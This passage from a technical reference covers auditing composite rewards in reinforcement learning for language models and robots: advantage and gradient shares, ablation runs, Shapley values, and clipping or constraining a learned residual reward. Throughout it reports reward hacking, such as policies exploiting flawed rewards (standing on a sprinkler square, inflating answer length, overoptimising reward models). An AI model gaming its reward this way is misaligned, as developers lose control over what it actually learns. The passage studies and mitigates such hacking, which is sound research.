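Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that GRPO's denominator is the square root of a sum of covariances. With two terms,

σ² = Var(R_exp) + Var(R_res) + 2 Cov(R_exp, R_res)

Terms with a large scale dominate this sum. CorrGRPO keeps the numerator but replaces each covariance in the denominator with the correlation, so the denominator for two varying terms is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation. A term that is constant within the group drops out of the denominator.

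All advantages in a group have the same denominator, so the residual's share within the group is the same as under GRPO, but the weight of each group changes. In the all-correct group, the verifier's contribution cancels, the denominator is 1 and the residual's advantages stay at ±0.05. The table applies each method to the batch with 70% uniform groups. These figures are also this reference's own.

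| Method | Residual's advantages, all-correct group | Residual's share, half-correct group | Residual's pooled share, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | 1% | 70% |
| GRPO without division by σ | ±0.05 | 1% | 3% |
| GDPO with equal weights | ±1 | 50% | 77% |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.05 | 1% | 5% |

Hu and colleagues trained code-writing models on seven rewards, including whether a program runs, passes its tests and runs fast. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.9% of LeetCode problems before training, 15.8% after training with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 24.1% with CorrGRPO. Smaller models gained less. None of the rewards was a learned model, so CorrGRPO's protection against a small residual follows from its formula and still needs to be tested. CorrGRPO does not protect against a reward model with a large scale, because the numerator keeps the original units.

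### Logging both terms

The record for each response should contain the prompt and its type, the training step, the final advantage, and both terms as they enter the total, after any scaling or clipping. Batch averages are not enough, as Wang's code shows. It received the terms separately but logged only their batch means, so nobody can calculate the small term's share of the spread from its logs.

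An auditor can use the record to compute the fraction of groups in which R_exp is constant, the average advantage share, and the pooled share. The pooled share is the sum of Cov(A_res, A) over all groups divided by the sum of Var(A). It is steadier than the average advantage share when σ varies. A single group of eight gives little information about the residual's share. If seven responses pass and one fails, the share in the example is −4% when the failing response has a positive residual and 7% when it has a negative one.

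The auditor should report these figures by prompt type and training step. The residual's share can be near 100% on both easy arithmetic, where everything passes, and very hard proofs, where everything fails, but near 1% on problems in between, so an overall average would not describe any of these groups.

Some learned rewards score a response against the others in its group, for example by its win rate or how much it differs from them. The coefficient in the code can then differ from the reward's effective weight in training, even without the division by σ. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that a bonus for pairwise diversity keeps only 3/7 of its proper weight in groups of eight and none in groups of two.

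An auditor can also track disagreement between rewards. *GPDPO* (2026) measures the fraction of responses whose separate advantages have opposite signs and the fraction of response pairs in which each response scores higher on at least one reward. Neither fraction measures how much a reward influences the training signal. In the half-correct group, the verifier and the residual disagree in sign on half of the responses, although the residual's share is 1%. In the all-correct group, they never disagree because the verifier contributes nothing.

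### Comparing the two policy gradients

Advantages are numbers attached to responses, while training changes the model's parameters. A residual that rewards the same trait on every prompt pushes the parameters in a consistent direction, while random scores of the same size largely cancel out. To see this difference, an auditor can compute the policy gradient twice on the same batch, once with A_exp and once with A_res. If g_exp and g_res are the two gradients and g is their sum, then

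gradient share of the residual = (‖g_res‖² + g_exp · g_res) / ‖g‖²

The residual's share depends as much on the angle between g_res and g_exp as on their lengths. If g_res is half as long as g_exp, its share is 30% when the cosine of that angle is 0.66, and zero when the cosine is −0.5.

For the two gradients to add up to the actual one, both parts must use the same σ, and the auditor should measure them at the first update on a fresh batch, when clipping has no effect (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025). In later updates, clipping depends on the sign of each advantage, so the two gradients no longer add up exactly. The auditor should record the gradient of the KL penalty separately.

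*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes separate gradients for two rewards at every step to combine them better. Comparing the gradients requires only their lengths and dot product, but each gradient takes its own backward pass, so an auditor might make the comparison every fifty steps. In one experiment, both rewards were learned models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so the comparison is practical for opaque terms too.

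The gradients of two terms can have a negative cosine even when the terms don't conflict. When *GUPO* (2026) compared gradients from different prompts under GRPO, 46.5% of the 563 pairs had a negative cosine. An auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the cosine between the gradients of one term on two halves of the batch. A single cosine for the whole network can also hide a local conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the frequency and size of conflicts varied substantially between parts of the network. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) maps cosines layer by layer for training on mathematics and code, where programs score the responses, and on creative writing, where a language model judges them. Both papers compare subject areas, so they only suggest what might happen between two terms that score the same response.

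### From signal to behavior

Two terms with the same share of the signal can have very different effects. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agents could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agents never collapsed as they did under the prediction reward, which drove success to nearly zero. The advantage share doesn't measure whether the policy can find a way to earn the reward.

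A large change in the signal can also leave behavior almost the same. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, halving the weight of the length reward changed the fraction of overlong AIME responses by less than one percentage point under both GRPO and GDPO. Under GDPO, halving a weight cuts that term's variance to a quarter, which would reduce its share from 50% to 20% if the two rewards were uncorrelated and both varied. The model still stayed under the limit because doing so was much easier than solving the problems. Overlong responses clearly became more common only at a quarter of the original weight.

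A term's share can even fall because the policy has learned to earn that reward. In those runs, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps. After that, most groups had no variation in length reward, so it contributed nothing to the advantage in those groups. An auditor who logged only the last 100 steps would have found that the length reward had a small share, even though it had made the answers short.

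## Testing the trained policy with one term removed

An auditor can find out what a term does to behavior by training the policy again without it. The auditor does three runs from the same reference policy, one on R_exp alone, one on R_res alone and one on R_tot, then compares what the three policies do and how they score on both terms, including any term they weren't trained on. Some of the experiments described earlier removed a term in this way. Mu and colleagues trained models with and without their safety rules, and Lamparth and colleagues left out the length penalty in their runs at λ = 0.

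### Three policies from one reward

The formula for π* gives the outcome of all three runs for the four-response example. The average R_exp equals the pass rate because the verifier returns 0 or 1.

| Trained on | Average R_exp at β = 0.3 | Average R_res at β = 0.3 | KL at β = 0.3 | Average R_exp at KL 0.87 | Average R_res at KL 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference policy) | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0 | – | – |
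| R_exp alone | 0.92 | 0.0003 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.0003 |
| R_res alone | 0.01 | 2.87 | 6.43 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| R_tot | 0.27 | 2.12 | 4.54 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

At β = 0.3, removing the residual raises the pass rate from 27% to 92%, although the residual accounted for only 3.7% of the variance in reward before training.

With the same β, the three policies end up at very different distances from the reference policy. Comparing policies at the same β shows what a developer would get by deleting the reward model from the code and changing nothing else. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence shows whether the residual changes the direction in which the policy moves or only how far it moves. At a divergence of 0.87, removing the residual raises the pass rate from 67% to 92%, so the residual does change the direction, but the effect is much smaller than at the same β.

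An exact match in divergence isn't always possible. A policy trained on R_exp alone can't diverge from the reference by more than log(1/0.3) = 1.2, because at that point it always answers B. The practical solution is to save checkpoints throughout each run, plot behavior against divergence, and compare the runs over the range that all of them reach.

### Dividing the effect between the terms

The effects measured by removing each term don't sum to the effect of training on both. At β = 0.3, adding the residual to the explicit term lowers the pass rate by 65 points (from 92% to 27%), and adding the explicit term to the residual raises it by 26 points (from 1% to 27%). These effects sum to about −40 points, but training on both terms lowered the pass rate by only 3 points, from 30% to 27%. The two terms shift the same probability in opposite directions, so the effect of each depends on whether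 the other is present.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide such a joint effect by averaging over the orders in which one could add the terms. If v(K) is the measured behavior of a policy trained on the set of terms K, then the value of term i among m terms is

φ_i = Σ_K [ |K|! (m − |K| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(K with i) − v(K) ]

where the sum runs over every set K that leaves out i. According to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is the only rule with four properties: the values add up to the whole effect, interchangeable terms get equal values, a term that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for a sum of two outcomes are the sums of the separate values.

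Two terms can be added in only two orders. The explicit term adds 62 points when it comes first and 26 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +44. The residual adds −29 points when it comes first and −65 when it comes second, so its value is −47. The two values sum to −3, the total effect of adding both terms. Giving each term half of the interaction is a convention, not a result of the runs. The variance share follows the same convention, since it is the Shapley value for v = Var(reward). An auditor should report all four pass rates next to the Shapley values, because a developer can't tell from the −47 alone that deleting the residual would gain 65 points.

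Training on every combination of terms takes three runs for two terms but 127 for seven. Skipping some combinations would save money, but *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) criticizes a method that did this with the features an agent observes, because its results no longer have the properties that justify the formula. The choice of v also matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that dividing an agent's estimate of its future reward among observed features produced numbers unrelated to the agent's behavior or performance. Neither paper studied reward terms, but the safe choice for v is still something measured on the finished policy, such as its pass rate.

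### Residual Reward Models

The most thorough ablations of a reward of the form R_exp + R_res come from the robots of Cao and colleagues. For action a in state s, their reward is

R_tot(s,a) = R_exp(s,a) + R_res(s, a, R_exp(s,a))

The residual is an ensemble of three small networks that receive the explicit reward's value as an extra input, and a tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. To train it, Cao and colleagues show a judge two 50-step segments of behavior and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of R_tot over each segment. This training changes only the residual's weights. The policy trains at the same time, and after each update to the residual, the program recomputes the rewards of all stored experience.

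The experiments used three kinds of starting reward: a hand-written formula based on distances, code written by GPT-5, and a network fitted to 50 demonstrations. Only the formula and the code are explicit terms, since nobody can read the fitted network. The eight simulated tasks were pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a door, unlocking a door, two walking tasks, and versions of the button and puck tasks in which the robot's only input is camera images. Each task had ten random seeds. A script with access to the true reward made the comparisons, 5,000 for most of the arm tasks. The baseline, PEBBLE, learns the whole reward from comparisons and so has no explicit term. All three kinds of starting reward outperformed it on the arm tasks.

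Cao and colleagues trained policies for button pressing and door unlocking on the starting reward alone, without the residual. Success never exceeded 60%. Adding the residual raised it to 100%, even when the starting reward included only the distance from the hand to the object. In the camera versions, success with the starting reward alone stayed near 0%, because a reward that can't use the object's current position doesn't describe the task.

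They also reversed the sign of the hand-written formula, so that it penalized approaching the button. A policy trained on the reversed formula alone learned nothing useful, but one trained on the full reward still reached 100%. The reversed formula supplied most of the total reward for roughly the first 30,000 steps, but the residual soon outweighed it. The total reward's agreement with the true preferences rose to nearly 100% within 50,000 steps. Another version of the paper, *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025), lists the reversed formula among the starting rewards that improved performance. On door unlocking, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed formula than with PEBBLE.

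An explicit term can speed up learning without determining the goal. If the comparisons reflect a true reward r*, the residual learns roughly r* − R_exp, where R_exp is the explicit term. If that term's sign is reversed, the residual learns roughly r* + R_exp, so the total is about r* in both cases. But speed can matter a great deal when training time is limited. After 800,000 training steps in simulation, policies trained with an explicit term picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts on a physical robot, while policies trained without one never succeeded.

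The explicit term also matters more when the judge is unreliable. With 10% of the labels flipped, the success rate for button pressing was 98.8% with the hand-written formula and 16.0% for a baseline without it. With 15% flipped, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

These results are limited as evidence for an audit because Cao and colleagues refitted the residual every time they changed the explicit term, and they never trained a policy on a fitted residual alone. In a finished reward, the residual complements one particular explicit term. Reversing that term without refitting would give r* − 2R_exp, and the robot would probably fail. The ablations therefore show the effect of changing a term and repeating the whole procedure, not what each term contributes to an existing reward.

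Removing R_exp is also more complicated when the residual network receives its value as an input. Cao and colleagues explain the success with the reversed formula by saying that the residual learned to associate low values of the formula with preferred behavior, so the robot was still using the designer's formula through the residual. An auditor who deletes R_exp from the sum therefore has to decide whether the network should still receive it.

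### When the explicit term decides what the residual learns

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a case where the explicit term did largely determine the outcome. The researchers reran the method of Cao and colleagues on four tasks in which training on the designer's reward produces a policy that behaves very differently from what the designer intended: setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin, merging traffic onto a highway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The method did poorly, with three seeds per task.

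In the grid world, the designer's reward gives credit for standing on a sprinkler square, where the tomatoes only look watered, so the first policy went straight there. In the comparisons, attempts that passed more tomatoes on the way always won, and the residual learned to reward the few squares along that route. The next policy therefore took the same path, so the residual never received data about the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much better results from a learned correction when they compared the policy's attempts with those of a separate reference policy, which visited other squares.

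They suspect that Cao and colleagues succeeded because their starting rewards already made real progress toward the goal. That can't be the whole explanation, since a formula that rewards moving away from the button makes no such progress. The length of the comparisons may also have mattered. Cao and colleagues compared 50-step segments, while these tasks used whole episodes of 100 to 300 steps, and even longer segments for insulin. Longer comparisons make it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. The explicit term can also shape behavior by affecting what data is collected to train the residual, and comparing the sizes of the two terms would not reveal that effect.

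### Retraining on a frozen reward

An auditor usually receives a finished reward, so both terms should stay frozen while new policies train on them. The first new policy should train on the full frozen reward as a control, because training on a learned reward doesn't always reproduce the policy that was trained alongside it.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from comparisons while a policy trained on it. They then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, and for each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. With longer training between rounds, the original policy did better and the new policies did worse. McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons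 came to show almost entirely good behavior, which made the reward unreliable for policies just starting to train.

The run on R_res alone is the most vulnerable to this problem. Without the explicit term, the policy may reach situations for which nobody collected comparisons. Even if the run fails, the residual may have been responsible for most of the original policy's behavior. Language models are probably less vulnerable, because every run starts from a competent reference policy instead of random weights.

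Training time can also spoil the control. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their frozen, corrected rewards and got near-optimal results for traffic, lockdowns and insulin. But the insulin policy did worse when it trained for much longer than the policies had while the correction was being learned, so they recommend using the same number of steps.

If removing a term doesn't change the policy's behavior, that result holds only for the environment the auditor tested. The faulty reward that Michaud and colleagues studied did little harm in their grid world. But because it rewarded the goal's disappearance, the agent would go to an object that destroys the goal if one were added, and would earn no true reward.

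### A language model trained on length alone

For language models, the closest experiment replaced the learned reward with a single readable feature. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B, a small open model, with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. One run used a learned reward model. Another used only the response's length:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length. They did this on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). The table gives each policy's win rate against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by simulated annotators, with the average length in tokens in parentheses. The last row involves no training: it takes the longest of eight responses from the original model.

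| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The win rates suggest that the reward models contributed almost nothing beyond length, but an auditor who compared only win rates would have missed a large difference in behavior. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward wrote answers about twice as long as the one trained on length, though their win rates were nearly equal. The simulated annotators may themselves favor longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The learned reward model was also the entire reward, and length was a stand-in for it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one term is removed from a sum.

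Another of their analyses needs no extra training run. They grouped responses from before and after training by length and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within the groups. The share was 2% for WebGPT, 53% for Stack and 27% for RLCD. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. It rose to 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

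### Scale, training time and seeds

Removing a term usually shrinks the reward, which has the same effect as raising β. For example, a residual that is exactly twice the verifier's score adds no information, but at β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 30%, removing it lowers the pass rate from 90% to 54%. The difference disappears when the two policies are compared at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

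Singhal and colleagues found that changing only the reward's scale can make a policy's answers much shorter. In one experiment, they subtracted a running average from the reward and divided the result by a running standard deviation, which stayed nearly constant. The average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 to 128 tokens, although the reward still ranked responses in the same order at any given moment. An auditor who saw such a change after deleting a term might easily blame the missing term when the cause was the change in scale.

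GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which avoids part of this problem, but it can leave the two policies with very different amounts of training after the same number of steps. In the earlier batch with 70% uniform groups, a run on R_exp alone gets a useful signal from only 30% of its data, while the run on R_tot learns something from all of it.

Random variation between runs can hide a real effect or create a false one. If the pass rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 4.1 points with three seeds per run and 2.2 points with ten. To be convincing, the difference has to exceed about 8 points with three seeds or 4.5 points with ten. Using the same seeds in each run helps a little because the prompts come in the same order, but the policies soon write different responses and the random draws no longer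 match. With two terms, a Shapley value is about 40% less noisy than the effect of a single removal because it averages over more runs.

### Estimates without retraining

Three training runs with several seeds each may exceed an auditor's budget. The auditor can instead reweight one set of reference responses, as described earlier for R_tot, and repeat the calculation for R_exp and R_res. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), roughly indicates how reliable each estimate is. In the four-response example at β = 0.3, 10,000 samples give an effective sample size of about 3,500 for the explicit term alone but only about 20 for the total, because the total puts most of the weight on the ten or so samples of D. If D never appeared in the sample, the effective sample size would look large enough, but the estimate would be wrong.

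Best-of-n selection has the same problem. In the example, choosing the best of eight responses by R_tot gives a pass rate of 93.5%, and choosing by R_exp gives 94.2%, so the residual seems harmless. Selection would need about 1,200 samples per prompt to pick D as often as the optimized policy does at β = 0.3. Singhal and colleagues also found that choosing the longest of eight responses did worse than training on length on all three datasets. The two methods didn't reward length in exactly the same way, but the 12-point gap on RLCD is large. Best-of-n is a reasonable check for effects that appear early in training, but it can easily miss effects that need strong optimization.

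If a trained policy already exists, the auditor can work backwards from its probabilities. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = R_exp(x,y) + R_res(x,y) − β · log Z(x)

The last term belongs to neither part of the reward, but it cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt. The left side is 2 points higher for D than for B, with the explicit term contributing −1 and the residual +3.

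Real policies only approximate π*, so the auditor can compute the left side from the two models' probabilities and regress it on R_exp and R_res, centered within each prompt. At the exact optimum, both coefficients are . If they were 0.4 for the explicit term and 0.9 for the residual, training would have followed the residual more closely. Neither term explains the remaining variation, which may arise because learning one response also altered others. The regression becomes unreliable if the two terms are strongly correlated. It also describes only this run, and a policy trained without the residual might have found responses that this one never tried.

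### Component-wise value functions

Robots and game-playing agents make many decisions in a row, and an auditor may want to know which term was behind a particular one. Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s,a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the reward is a sum, so is the value:

Q(s,a) = Q_exp(s,a) + Q_res(s,a)

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explain the choice of one action over another by the difference between their values on each reward component. For rewards with many components, they also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

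The components have to describe the same policy. An older method learned each component as if the agent would act only to maximize that component, and Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail. In a grid world, the agent stood right below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would collect gold next, and its value for treasure as if it would come back for the treasure, but it did neither. The method Juozapaitis and colleagues propose updates every component using the action that is best for the total. They prove that the components then converge to the correct values, at least when the agent stores them in a table.

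They applied it to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. The reward includes 100 points for landing, a penalty of 100 for crashing, and several small shaping rewards that guide the craft toward the pad. The shaping rewards governed almost every decision, even close to the ground, where crashing should have been the main concern.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to continuous actions, such as motor commands, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They define a component's ideal influence as the distance between the best action with the component and the best action after retraining without it. Measuring this would require retraining once per component, so they approximate it with a single step of policy improvement. Because the component values sum to the total value, the approximation depends only on how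 steeply the component's own value changes with the action, so a component that adds the same amount to every action has no influence, even if that amount is large.

In one case, they backed up the measurement with new training runs. A simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course often stood still early in training, and the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training, the robot made more progress early on, on average across ten runs.

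*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the preparation by having a language model rewrite a reward's code so that it returns each component separately. But a learned residual would still come out as one component. For language models trained with GRPO, the auditor would also have to fit a value function for each term, because the algorithm doesn't learn one.

Component values also can't replace retraining. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, they describe what to expect under the current policy, so reweighting them doesn't predict what a newly optimized policy would do. In the four-response example, the residual score averages 0.003 under the reference policy, and we couldn't predict from that average that training on the total would raise it to 2.12.

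## Limiting the size of the residual

In the four-response example, deleting the residual raised the pass rate from 27% to 92%. But deletion also discards anything the reward model learned that the rules don't cover. A developer who wants to keep the residual can cap it instead. The cap can apply to the residual's scores, the policy's average rewards, the policy's distance from another policy, or the length of training.

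### The explicit return that a bound protects

Suppose that clipping keeps the residual between −ε and ε at every step. With a discount factor of γ, the residual can then add or subtract at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) over a whole episode. Let J_exp(π) and J_res(π) be the average discounted totals that a policy π earns on the two terms. Let π_E be the best policy for the explicit term alone and π_T the best policy for the total. Because nothing beats π_T on the total,

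J_exp(π_T) + J_res(π_T) ≥ J_exp(π_E) + J_res(π_E)

and rearranging gives

J_exp(π_E) − J_exp(π_T) ≤ J_res(π_T) − J_res(π_E) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

Adding the residual therefore reduces the explicit return that the policy achieves by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200. If the explicit reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, the best and worst possible returns differ by only 100, so the bound excludes no possible return. If it lies between −10 and 10, they differ by 2,000, and the reduction is at most a tenth of that range. The discount factor cancels when the bound is expressed as a fraction of the range of possible returns, leaving 2ε divided by the range of the explicit reward at a single step. For a reward between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a reduction of at most 10% of the range requires ε to be at most 0.05.

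The robot rewards of Cao and colleagues have a loose bound of this kind. Their derivation included a penalty on the residual's squared size, but in practice they replaced it with the tanh that keeps the output between −1 and 1. They also standardized the designer's reward to a standard deviation of about 1 to give the two terms similar magnitudes. The residual can therefore shift the reward at any step by up to about one standard deviation of the designer's formula in either direction. That is enough to outweigh the formula much of the time, which fits their success when the formula was reversed.

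A language model that receives one score per response makes a single decision, so its allowance is 2ε. With a KL penalty, the guarantee applies to the average explicit reward minus β times the divergence.

### The change in odds

For the penalized optimum π*, a bound also limits how far the residual can change the odds between any two responses. Dividing the formula for π* with the residual by the same formula without it leaves a factor of

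exp( [R_res(x,y₁) − R_res(x,y₂)] / β ) ≤ exp(2ε/β)

At β = 0.3, a bound of 0.5 lets the residual change the odds between two responses by up to a factor of 28. In the four-response example, the verifier's one point favors B by the same factor, so a residual that gave −0.5 to passing responses and 0.5 to failing ones would cancel the verifier and return the pass rate to 30%. A developer who wants to limit the residual's effect on any odds to a factor of 2 needs ε below 0.35β, or about 0.1 here.

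The actual residual does much less harm than this worst case. Clipping it at 0.5 lowers D's score from 3 to 0.5 and leaves the other scores at zero. At β = 0.3, D's probability falls from 71% to 0.06%, and the average R_exp returns to 0.92, which is almost exactly what training on the explicit term alone would give.

Clipping also removes the problem of heavy tails. In the construction of Kwa and colleagues, a policy gained 10 points of reward at a KL divergence of 0.0003 by occasionally producing responses with enormous scores. If the residual stays between −0.5 and 0.5, a policy that close to the reference can change the residual's average by at most about 0.012. (The limit is 2ε·√(KL/2), from Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability.)

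### Where the bound sits and how it bends

A hard clip gives equal scores to everything beyond the limit, while a smooth function such as tanh preserves the order but compresses the differences. Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several such functions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

shaped reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

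Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's response, and r_ref is its score for a response by the reference policy to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the shaped reward is the probability the reward model assigns to the policy's response being preferred over the reference response. Raising r from 0 to 1 point above r_ref adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 points above adds only 0.004.

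Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one pass through the data. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Squared penalty during reward model training | 0.0% |
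| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference responses | 70.8% |

The clip failed completely, and the policy trained with it wrote answers more than three times as long as the original model's. One plausible reason is that the clip's limits moved with the running mean. The mean rose as the policy learned to earn more reward, so a response that scored above the current average always earned extra. The sigmoid, by contrast, eventually flattens because its reference responses stay fixed. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward also reduced the damage. A developer should therefore fix the limits before training, using scores from the reference policy.

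These experiments used the reward model as the entire reward, so they don't show how a sigmoid affects the balance between two terms. The benefit also varied. Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model, didn't collapse with or without the sigmoid, and the sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues also found little improvement in the best checkpoint of a run; the sigmoid mainly kept the policy good for longer.

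### Norm penalties and reward repair

A norm penalty like the one in APHYNITY discourages large residuals during training, but it sets no maximum and does little to limit the scores of rare responses such as D.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalize the residual selectively. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, assumes that the designer's reward mostly errs by scoring bad behavior too highly. It adds a learned correction g and trains it on comparisons between attempts by the current policy and attempts by a reference policy. The training loss has three parts:

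- the usual Bradley-Terry loss for R_exp + g;
- λ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs that the designer's reward already ranks as the person did;
- λ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred attempt, over the remaining pairs.

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the correction over a whole attempt τ. The penalty applies to every attempt except the losing one in a wrongly ranked pair, so the easiest way to fit the comparisons is to lower that attempt's reward. The weight λ is 10 divided by the number of pairs that the designer's reward ranked correctly, so it shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

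They tested the method on the lockdown, insulin, traffic and tomato tasks, with simulated preferences and nine seeds per method. Repair significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. Once comparisons had begun, no alternative significantly outperformed it on any task. Without the two penalties, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. In the tomato world, the unpenalized correction learned to reward the squares that the reference policy visited, and the new policy stopped exploring the others.

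The penalties weren't enough by themselves. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added them to the method of Cao and colleagues, it matched the efficiency of repair only on traffic. The method also puts no lasting limit on the correction, because λ fades. It steers the residual toward the designer's mistakes, but a developer who needs a guarantee would still have to add a bound.

### A floor on the explicit reward

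Instead of limiting the residual's scores, a developer can require a minimum average explicit reward c:

maximize the average of R_tot − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to an average R_exp of at least c

The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which sets the price of falling short. For a fixed λ, the policy trains on (1 + λ)R_exp + R_res, so the constraint amounts to an automatic increase in the explicit term's weight. After each batch, the program updates

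λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (c − average R_exp))

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this alternation between policy and multiplier as the usual approach. In the four-response example at β = 0.3, keeping the pass rate at or above 90% requires λ = 0.96.

With a fixed set of responses, finding λ is easy because raising it never lowers the optimal policy's constrained reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses this property in an experiment where a policy chooses between two given answers. The policy is trained to maximize a learned safety score subject to a floor on a learned helpfulness score. Training reduced the shortfall below the floor from 0.24 to 0.0006 and also improved the safety score.

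A constraint can also stop a reward from rising too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), training GPT-2, an early small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, a formula that measures how well the model's words match a person's actual reply. The other came from a neural classifier that checks whether the two replies have the same intent. This comes close to a partly interpretable reward, since a person can read the formula but not the classifier.

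For each reward, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the value above which increases made the text worse on a separate set of automatic metrics. Their best method used these values as targets, holding both rewards there while keeping the policy close to the reference. The multiplier on a reward could become negative, in which case training pushed that reward back down. The method scored higher than ordinary PPO with tuned weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets that were 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Estimating the targets jointly worked better than estimating them one reward at a time, because the two rewards are correlated.

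Finding the targets required about ten extra runs and a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run, but it still needs that measure.

Learned multipliers can react too slowly, staying high after the policy has met the constraint, so Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the momentum of the updates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements their method but replaces its tanh limit on the multipliers with simple clipping, because the tanh slowed the multipliers down. Any limit on λ also limits what the constraint can enforce. In the four-response example, a maximum of 1 would cap the pass rate at 91%, even if the developer requested a higher floor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces learned multipliers with a fixed penalty that applies only while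 the policy violates the constraint.

An average constraint doesn't guarantee that each prompt passes. A policy can meet a 90% floor by passing every easy prompt and mostly following the residual on the hard ones. Separate floors for each prompt type reduce this risk, but each floor needs its own multiplier.

### Staying near the explicit term's own policy

The auditor may already have trained a policy π_E on R_exp alone for the tests with one term removed. That policy can serve as a new reference. If a second stage of training starts from π_E, rewards only the residual, and charges β₂ per unit of divergence from π_E, its optimum is

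π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( R_exp(x,y)/β + R_res(x,y)/β₂ )

Setting β₂ = β gives the same policy as training on the total. At the exact optimum, changing β₂ only rescales the residual, so doubling β₂ has the same effect as halving every residual score. But the developer can also measure the policy's divergence from π_E directly and stop training when it reaches a set limit. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most 0.02 can't change the average pass rate by more than 10 percentage points, whatever the residual rewards.

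Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a KL penalty slows training and that several recent projects have dropped it when training on rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including those with reward models and with a language model as the judge. But it doesn't bound the odds, and their theory doesn't cover mistakes that extend over a broad, flat region of the reward.

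### DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps

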